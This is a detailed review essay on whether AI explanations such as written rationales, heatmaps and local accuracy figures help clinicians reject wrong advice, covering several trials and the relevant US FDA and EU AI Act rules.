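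The model assumes that the AI's explanations are, on average, equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues contrast this with conversation between people, where hesitation and hedging tell listeners that the speaker may be unsure. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a right or a wrong diagnosis. If the explanations for wrong advice were noticeably less convincing, readers could discount that advice, and the argument would be much weaker.

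Some proponents of this view claim only that explanations do not help readers reject wrong advice. Others claim that explanations make readers accept wrong advice more often. The second claim is stronger and has less evidence.

### Medical students and GPT-4o

Khanna and colleagues tested the stronger claim on 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school. Each student chose among five drugs in 15 written cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the bank's 817 questions correctly. The students had scored 61.7% on ten such questions beforehand. Some students saw only a recommendation, and others also saw a written rationale. In each group, half saw a single drug and half saw two drugs with a probability for each.

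In one case, a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack years earlier needed a drug to lower his blood fats. His triglycerides were very high and his LDL cholesterol was somewhat above target. GPT-4o assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its rationale was that fenofibrate works particularly well against severely raised triglycerides, but statins come first in very high-risk patients whose LDL is above target. The choice depends on which abnormal value matters more, and the rationale contains no support for its answer to that question, so students could check it only if they already knew the answer and didn't need the rationale.

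The researchers asked for beliefs at three points in every case. First, the student read the case and divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs. Next, before seeing any advice, the student predicted how concentrated that division would be after the advice. The researchers measured concentration as the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.2 for someone who gives every drug 20% and 1 for someone who puts everything on one drug. Finally, the student saw the advice and divided the 100 points again.

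A payment rule paid students more, on average, for reporting their true beliefs than for exaggerating. For each division of points, they received 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the correct values, which were 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. If a student believes that B has a 70% chance of being right and E a 30% chance, reporting those figures earns 1.58 yuan on average, while claiming to be certain of B earns 1.40.

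The second question measured how much students expected to learn. A student who starts at 0.4 and expects to reach 0.85 expects three-quarters of the possible gain, which gives a trust score of 0.75. Students who were due to receive explanations had slightly higher scores. When the advice turned out to be right, they averaged 0.815, compared with 0.782 for students who received advice without explanations.

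In the main results, "accuracy" means the probability students gave the right drug in their final answer, which is an unusual use of the term. The table splits these results by whether the student's first choice was right.

| Student's first choice | AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
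| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The best evidence for the persuasion view comes from the two rows where only the student or only the AI was right. Explanations moved students 13.8 points towards the right drug when the AI was correcting them, and 14.4 points away from it when the AI was misleading them. If students could tell good rationales from bad ones, the first figure would have been much larger than the second. The students also became more confident after wrong advice, with the concentration of their final beliefs rising from 0.840 to 0.886.

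The wrong advice itself had a larger effect than the explanation, however. In cases that the AI got wrong, students whose first choice was right had initially placed about 80% on the right drug. A wrong recommendation with no explanation lowered that to 35.7%, a fall of about 44 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have had to be to justify each change of belief. If a student went from 30% confidence in a drug to 85% after the AI recommended it, their formula implies that the student treated the AI as right about 77% of the time (the paper's worked example says 85%, which doesn't follow from the formula). On average, students with explanations acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are above the AI's true accuracy of 73.4%.

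Most of this excess trust was present without explanations, when the corresponding figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations raised them by only about 4 and 3 points. The excess was also not necessarily all a mistake. The instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 85% was consistent with them. A rationale may also remind a student of a medical fact, which is a sound reason to move further than a bare recommendation would justify.

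The researchers' evidence that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong is weaker. Students who saw explanations changed their beliefs more, and the increase was larger for wrong advice than for right. But right advice often matches what a student already thinks, so there is little to change. Even without explanations, students changed their beliefs more after wrong advice.

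Showing probabilities did not solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, explanations made students lose 6.6 points if the advice listed two drugs with probabilities and 3.1 points if it named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that an explanation turns expressed uncertainty into false certainty. But the difference between the two losses is small relative to their margins of error. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation also still placed slightly more on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single drug without one (10.4%). The experiment's public registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), does not list separate outcomes for right and wrong advice either, so the analysis is less closely tied to an advance plan than "preregistered" suggests.

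### When the gain outweighs the loss

The net effect of explanations again depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then:

net effect = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

The net effect is zero when *a* equals loss / (gain + loss). With a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, the break-even accuracy is 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. At the experiment's accuracy of 73.4%, the net benefit is 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

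The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different figures for the same experiment, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The draft's introduction puts the net benefit at 3.2, but the formula gives 1.9 for the abstract's figures. The body of the draft shows that the 3.2 comes from a different pair, 6.0 and 4.4, which the later version attributes to a regression. The draft's table of results already has 6.3 and 4.9, so the figures in the abstract look like a mistake.

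| Figures used | Gain | Loss | Break-even accuracy | Net effect at 73.4% | Net effect at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in both versions | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% | +3.3 | +5.7 |
| Regression | 6.0 | 4.4 | 42% | +3.2 | +5.5 |
| Abstract of the draft | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% | +1.9 | +3.9 |

With any of these sets, explanations are worthwhile on average in this experiment, because the AI was more accurate than the students. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's choice every time would have averaged 73.4%. Students averaged about 68% with bare advice and 71% with explanations, so the explanations helped by bringing them closer to copying the AI. The same shift toward the AI's answers would probably have hurt readers who were more accurate than the AI.

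The gain from correct explanations can also be much smaller. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over a control group without explanations. If correct explanations truly bring no gain, explanations would do net harm unless they were always correct, although a trial of this size could easily miss a modest gain.

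The 95% column is the least reliable part of the table, because the formula assumes that gain and loss stay the same as the AI improves. Clinicians who know a system is nearly always right will probably follow its bare advice more readily. If they already place 97% on the right answer when the AI is correct, an explanation can add at most 3 points, less than half the gain in the experiment. They may also stop checking for rare errors, in which case wrong advice would do more harm even without an explanation. The experiment can't show whether an explanation would add to that harm or make little difference to clinicians who would have followed the AI anyway.

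The formula also gives equal weight to points lost and points gained. At 73.4% accuracy, the benefit disappears if a point lost to wrong advice does about three and a half times as much harm as a point gained does good. The harm from a missed cancer could easily exceed the harm from an unnecessary scan by more than that ratio. A change in probability also doesn't always change the treatment, since a student who raises the probability assigned to a drug from 87% to 94% still prescribes it.

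Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, for instance only when the model is highly confident. They estimate a benefit of 4.4 points per case where this rule applies, compared with 3.3 for showing explanations every time. But the rule would apply to only 52% of cases, so the benefit averaged over all cases is about 2.3 points, less than from always explaining. Their other proposal, to explain only to the less skilled half of physicians, has the same flaw. A selective rule also needs a way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. The model's confidence was little help here because its high-confidence answers were right 74.4% of the time, one point better than its average.

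Hospitals are unlikely to buy a system that is right less than 44% of the time, but a model that is accurate overall can fall below that level for one group of patients. If the AI were right for only 30% of patients over 80, the students' gain and loss would imply that explanations lowered accuracy in that group by about 1.5 points.

### Biased models with obviously wrong heatmaps

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built models with this kind of fault. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, and gave them short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways)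 was a cause.

The clinicians judged two patients without AI, then six with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. A standard model produced the scores for three of the six patients, and a biased model produced the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did so for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or above, and the third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases were standard. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50.

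An example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows how the pneumonia fault looked on screen. The researchers had trained a model to estimate age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Bone density is a clue to age, so the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae but not the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was faulty.

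| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, scores and heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The 11.3-point decline in accuracy is an average over three diseases, but the bias affected only one, so accuracy on that disease probably fell further. If accuracy on the other two didn't change, the drop was about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that most of the decline was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. The biased models could only raise a score, so the experiment doesn't test how heatmaps affect clinicians when an AI overlooks a disease.

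These results are strong evidence that bad advice misleads clinicians, and evidence that a heatmap in plainly the wrong place is a poor safeguard. They do not support the claim that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw scores alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Antidepressants and an empty explanation

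An antidepressant prescription is harder to check than a pneumonia diagnosis, because several drugs may be reasonable and it may take weeks to find out whether one works. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of antidepressant recommendations with 220 US clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Five experts had scored each drug for each imaginary patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The clinicians chose a drug in five scenarios without advice and 12 with advice. In a third of the 12, the recommended drug was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

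The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and labelled each as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form an opinion of one system's reliability. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with four influential items from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules written by experts, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients with insomnia. Others had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The placebo tested whether people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Without any recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

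| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Influential items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall, but of the four types, only the one with influential items lowered them by a statistically significant amount compared with unaided decisions. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse, and suggest that the short list was easier to use than the fuller prescribing rules. The more relevant comparison is with wrong recommendations that had no explanation, where the score was 0.298. With influential items it was 0.262, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. With prescribing rules it was 0.327, but that difference was not significant either.

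The persuasion view also predicts higher scores when an explanation accompanies a right recommendation, but none of the three kinds of explanation produced a noticeable gain. The placebo didn't make clinicians follow the advice more in either column. This may be because they gave the advice little weight to begin with. Always taking the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but clinicians with advice averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Explanations have little chance to increase reliance among people who mostly ignore the system, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would affect people who trust it.

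### How far this applies to trained clinicians

Defenders of explanations can point out that the clearest evidence for this view comes from students. A fifth-year student who doesn't know when fenofibrate comes before a statin has no basis for rejecting a fluent explanation of it, but a cardiologist does. Khanna and colleagues, who tested only students, answer that practising physicians may be even easier to persuade because they are short of time. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment whose lead author concludes that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the easiest to mislead.

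The experienced radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues are a better test, and their results do not fit the simple view that explanations make all advice more persuasive. They accepted more wrong diagnoses when shown differential lists but not when shown step-by-step rationales, which should also have increased acceptance if that view were right. In the Milan study, participants accepted fewer wrong ratings with heatmaps, although the order of the readings may explain part of the difference.

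The JAMA result is also compatible with a larger benefit than headlines about it suggest. When the models were biased, the confidence interval for the effect of heatmaps ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 points would mean that heatmaps undid nearly two-thirds of the damage done by the biased models, while a loss would mean that they added to it. Because the bias affected one of the three diseases, the plausible range for that disease alone is about three times as wide. The experiment was too small to show whether heatmaps are useless or moderately useful as a safeguard.

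The clinicians also had little preparation for the task. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of them did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone unaware of this might mistake colour over the collarbones for a quirk of the display. Jabbour said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Training might therefore make the same heatmaps more useful, but her experiment did not include a trained group. Until someone tests this, a hospital that installs heatmaps without teaching staff to read them has little reason to expect better results than hers.

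## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues followed a faulty model even when its heatmaps highlighted something other than the disease. One response is to stop asking clinicians to judge a model's reasons and rely instead on how well the system performs in tests. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case for this in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* on the "false hope" of current explanation methods. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls their position the Validation View. Under this view, a clinician may use a system's output without knowing how the system reached it, once the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass.

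### What an explanation can't establish about one patient

A heatmap that is red over the right upper lobe looks the same whether the model responded to cloudy tissue or to a cable. A physician who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the tissue, because people tend to interpret ambiguous pictures to fit what they already believe. Most methods also construct the explanation after the model has given its advice, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote a study of heatmaps, considers them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

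In their Lancet article, Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations as an overall check on a model but object to them as a guide to a single case, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). For example, a developer who looks through heatmaps for thousands of X-rays may notice that they keep marking cables in red, and can then repair the model.

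Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. A clinician who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. This is a fair limit on the objection, but clinicians can still miss errors when the inputs are readable. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians saw explanations built from blood tests and symptoms and still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

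### The comparison with drugs

Proponents of validation point out that medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Physicians prescribed aspirin before they knew exactly how it worked, because it was reliable for certain complaints. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues add the case of scurvy in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). A trial showed that citrus fruit worked before anyone knew why, and the fruit probably saved thousands of sailors. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI by the same standard, preferably in randomised trials.

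The comparison with aspirin shows that not knowing how something works is no reason in itself to refuse it when it does work. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how much testing is enough. Pierce and colleagues cite an objection by Véliz and others that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can deal with these changes by freezing the software or by testing each new version.

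A harder problem is that an AI system's test results often don't hold at other hospitals. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over to other hospitals if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient. An AI system, however, can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or how staff label data differ. He describes an eye-disease model that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting there.

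A local test would have exposed the lighting problem, which an explanation display would not have fixed. Acting on this objection therefore means doing more validation and repeating it at each hospital, which is expensive. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials are slow, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date.

AI advice also differs from a drug like aspirin, which acts on the body whatever the physician thinks of it, because advice helps only if somebody follows it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency line for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised about 75% of arrests by themselves. On past calls, the system recognised more of them, and faster. A randomised trial confirmed the system's performance, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not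 recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than dispatchers without them. Those who received alerts rarely acted on them adequately, even though they knew how well the system had performed.

Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers did not trust the alerts, and point out that the alerts came with no explanation or level of confidence. They also mention the many false alarms, which are hard to avoid when fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest. If 100 of 10,000 calls concerned arrests, a system that caught 80 of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of the other calls would produce 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones. A dispatcher would have good reason to doubt any single alert. The trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. But the model's good results on its own did not carry over to the dispatchers,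 which shows that researchers need to test the system together with the people who use it.

Test results are also useful to clinicians only if they know what the system predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models for predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Two models could therefore each be "90% accurate" while predicting different things. Most models were described as using the same international definition, but many left out urine output, the part of that definition that best predicts patient outcomes.

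### Reliability on similar past patients

Validation usually produces an average, and Grote objects that an average may not show whether a system is reliable in a particular case. Suppose a system is right for 95% of patients overall but for only half of those with an old lung scar, who make up 2% of the total. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 people with scars, and the system would be wrong about roughly 10 of them, too few to affect the overall figure much. The 95% figure would badly mislead a physician treating one of these patients.

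Developers could instead tell the clinician how often the system was right for similar patients in the past. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for clinical AI in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a controlled study of 272 participants. According to the abstract, information about the system's performance on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

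The participants in the original study, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues' *Beyond Predictions* (2025), were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were not physicians, and their average age was 37. They guessed whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, a task the researchers chose partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expert knowledge.

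After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 40 people from a table of details such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups also saw advice from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict where the AI would go wrong. The tree grouped similar people, and the display showed the AI's local accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. Another group of participants saw the AI's own confidence in each prediction.

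The table shows the average scores and how each display changed the odds that participants followed the advice, compared with advice alone. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled. The last two columns separate the AI's errors by whether the confidence and local accuracy figures for each case were below or above 80%.

| Display | Correct answers | Odds, AI right | Odds, AI wrong, figures below 80% | Odds, AI wrong, figures above 80% |
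|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and local accuracy | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Gurney and colleagues are right about overall accuracy. Participants who learned only that the AI was 80% accurate followed its advice somewhat more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, and did not score significantly better than people without AI. Participants who saw the local accuracy figure did score significantly better, but they scored only 2.5 points higher than those who saw advice alone. That difference amounts to one more correct answer in 40 and could be due to chance. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scored slightly higher still.

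The abstract also describes the local figure as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original results do not support this. When the AI was wrong and the local figure was high, participants were more likely to follow its advice than if they had seen the advice alone. Someone who would otherwise follow such advice 80% of the time would follow it about 88% of the time. A high confidence score appeared to increase this even more, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. When the local figure was low, participants were less likely to follow wrong advice, and the same person would follow it about 69% of the time.

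Sensible people would behave this way, since a high figure is a reason to accept the advice. The benefit therefore depends on what share of errors come with a low figure. The researchers fixed that share at half in the experiment. They also chose cases in which local accuracy and confidence were either both above 80% or both below it, so neither display had much room to outperform the other. The two could differ more in medicine. GPT-4o's confident answers in the study by Khanna and colleagues were hardly more accurate than its less confident ones, whereas local accuracy is calculated by counting actual errors.

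Local figures would be harder to use in a hospital for two reasons. Participants in the income study learned after every answer whether they had been right, but a radiologist may wait months to find out or never do so. The researchers also had records of 196,665 Californians, while a hospital may have few patients who resemble the one in question. If the system was right for 12 of 20 similar patients, the local figure is 60%, but the system's true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Using a broader group would make the figure more precise but less relevant to the patient.

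### What explanations might offer besides accuracy

Holm defends explanations because they support shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient weigh the options together. He borrows an example in which an AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her physician can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that she can't make an informed choice without that reason. The ranking also can't determine what she should do, because that depends on what she values.

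The example shows that the patient needs a reason, but current explanation displays may not supply it. A list of influential inputs might include her age and the size of the tumour. That would explain the model's score, but not why the operation would be better for her. Cinà and colleagues, who favour explanations, acknowledge that these methods generally do not provide evidence about the effects of treatment. Her physician would still need studies of how similar women fared after each operation. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who defends explanations.) Grote proposes that clinicians tell patients in general terms how the system works, because interpreting charts of a model's output places too great a burden on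 patients.

Holm also argues that clinicians need to understand the evidence they use because they have to answer for their decisions. But a display that misstates how the model reached its output would not give them that understanding, and might leave them defending a decision on false grounds. Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that accuracy is enough to justify treating current patients as long as research continues into why the treatment works, because that knowledge will improve care for later patients.

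Explanations have been more useful for finding bias. Grote cites a study of models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers found that many of the models relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this problem if the test images have the same quirks. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

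Ghassemi and colleagues can accept all this, because it concerns developers and auditors who examine many cases. Cinà and colleagues also want clinicians to report suspicious explanations from daily practice, to help catch faults that appear only after installation. Clinicians would have to recognise those faults, and Jabbour and colleagues' results on whether they can are discouraging.

### What US and EU rules require

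In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but the exemption's criteria are law.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives in full the four criteria that software must meet to qualify. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, is that the developer must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

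This is a condition for avoiding device regulation, though people sometimes describe it as a US requirement that clinical AI explain itself. A program that finds pneumonia on an X-ray fails the first criterion and remains a device, even if it shows a heatmap. A program that lists treatment options from clinical guidelines for adults with symptoms of pneumonia could be exempt.

The FDA's idea of a "basis" also includes much that supporters of validation want. The agency recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing data. It does not recommend a particular type of explanation display, and it warns against giving the reader too much information.

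The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias and overriding its output. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not prescribe heatmaps, SHAP or any other explanation method.

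Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the AI's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. It does not cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, such as most software that reads X-rays.

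The EU has recently postponed much of this through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among the products with a later deadline.

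| EU provision | Clinical AI it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | High-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Most Annex III uses, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 on paper |

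Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that this date is unchanged. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Patients may therefore be unable to use the right before then.

### What the rules assume about clinicians

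The FDA's fourth criterion depends on whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. It does not require evidence that clinicians actually do this, or that they reject more wrong advice when they do, although the agency says that some developers may need usability testing. The criterion relies on professionals using their own judgement when they have the right information and enough time.

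The FDA recognises that this can fail. Its guidance describes automation bias and treats urgency as a cause of it, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for the exemption. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comment on the 6 January version of the guidance, calls the agency's assumption about automation bias controversial and notes that it rests on a single citation from 2004. Experiments on explanation displays suggest that the assumption may be too optimistic about unhurried decisions. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study faced no emergency, but written reasons still drew them further towards wrong drugs.

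The EU AI Act rests on a similar assumption. Article 14 requires a design that keeps overseers aware of automation bias, but people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch.

Both sets of rules also rely on clinicians to apply general information to particular patients. The FDA accepts validation results in the product's labelling, and the AI Act requires the instructions for use to include performance on specific groups, where appropriate. A physician reading an X-ray would then have to remember, for example, that the system had done poorly on people with scarred lungs. A local accuracy figure beside the advice would remove that need, but Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that a reassuring figure would also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

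## The view that timing and interaction decide whether explanations help

Supporters of a fourth view believe that the interface largely determines whether a physician glances at an explanation and accepts the advice, or uses the explanation to check the advice against the patient. They would change when the explanation appears and what the clinician has to do before acting on the advice, and they expect this to matter more than the choice between a heatmap and a written rationale. According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, systems that do equally well in technical tests can have very different results for patients if clinicians use them differently.

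Suppose the AI's rationale for the patient with the cough is again "focal opacity in the right upper lobe, consistent with pneumonia". A physician who reads this first will look for an opacity there and find one. A physician who has already written "old scar, no new infection" will notice the disagreement and have a reason to compare the image with last year's X-ray.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead they form a general opinion of how good the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can raise it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related risk that clinicians who leave recall or the ranking of diagnoses to an AI will also stop asking whether its output is well supported and applies to the patient.

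The effort of checking an answer seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Designers can make checking easier, for example by linking a claim to the blood test behind it, or make it harder to skip, such as by asking for a diagnosis before showing the advice. Neither approach gives clinicians medical knowledge they lack.

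### Recording a judgement first

In a human-first workflow, the interface hides the AI's advice until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, so the advice can't influence that first diagnosis and any disagreement with the AI is easy to see.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians. Participants worked through up to six written cases, based on real patients, with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI-first group could use the model from the start. The human-first group answered alone, with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the model and decided whether to revise them. The researchers had instructed the model to make its own assessment and comment on where it agreed with and differed from the physician's. Graders who did not know which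 group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The human-first group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's assessment. Both groups therefore did better with the AI, but the order made no significant difference to the overall score or the time taken. The AI-first group did score significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test that matters most for treatment.

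This result is limited evidence against recording a judgement first, because the model alone scored 87% and anything that brought physicians closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. Supporters of the human-first order expect it to help when the AI is wrong, but these averages combine the model's good and bad answers. In the human-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. The trial gave both groups the model's reasoning, so it tests the timing of explained advice but doesn't show whether the explanation itself helps.

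In the human-first order, the researchers told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 29 human-first cases, the model's independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the physician's answers. This overlap makes the model's list a poor check on the physician's diagnoses, and agreement between the two may give the physician false confidence. Software could avoid this by generating the model's assessment before passing it the physician's answers.

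Earlier experiments also suggest that recording a judgement first offers limited protection against wrong advice. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists shown a rating without a heatmap abandoned correct readings they had already recorded nearly as often as they followed wrong ratings they saw before recording a reading. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, students stated their beliefs before every piece of advice, but written explanations still moved those who had started with the right drug further towards a wrong one.

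### Forced pauses

Asking for a judgement first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions to make people think more carefully. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples from these fields.

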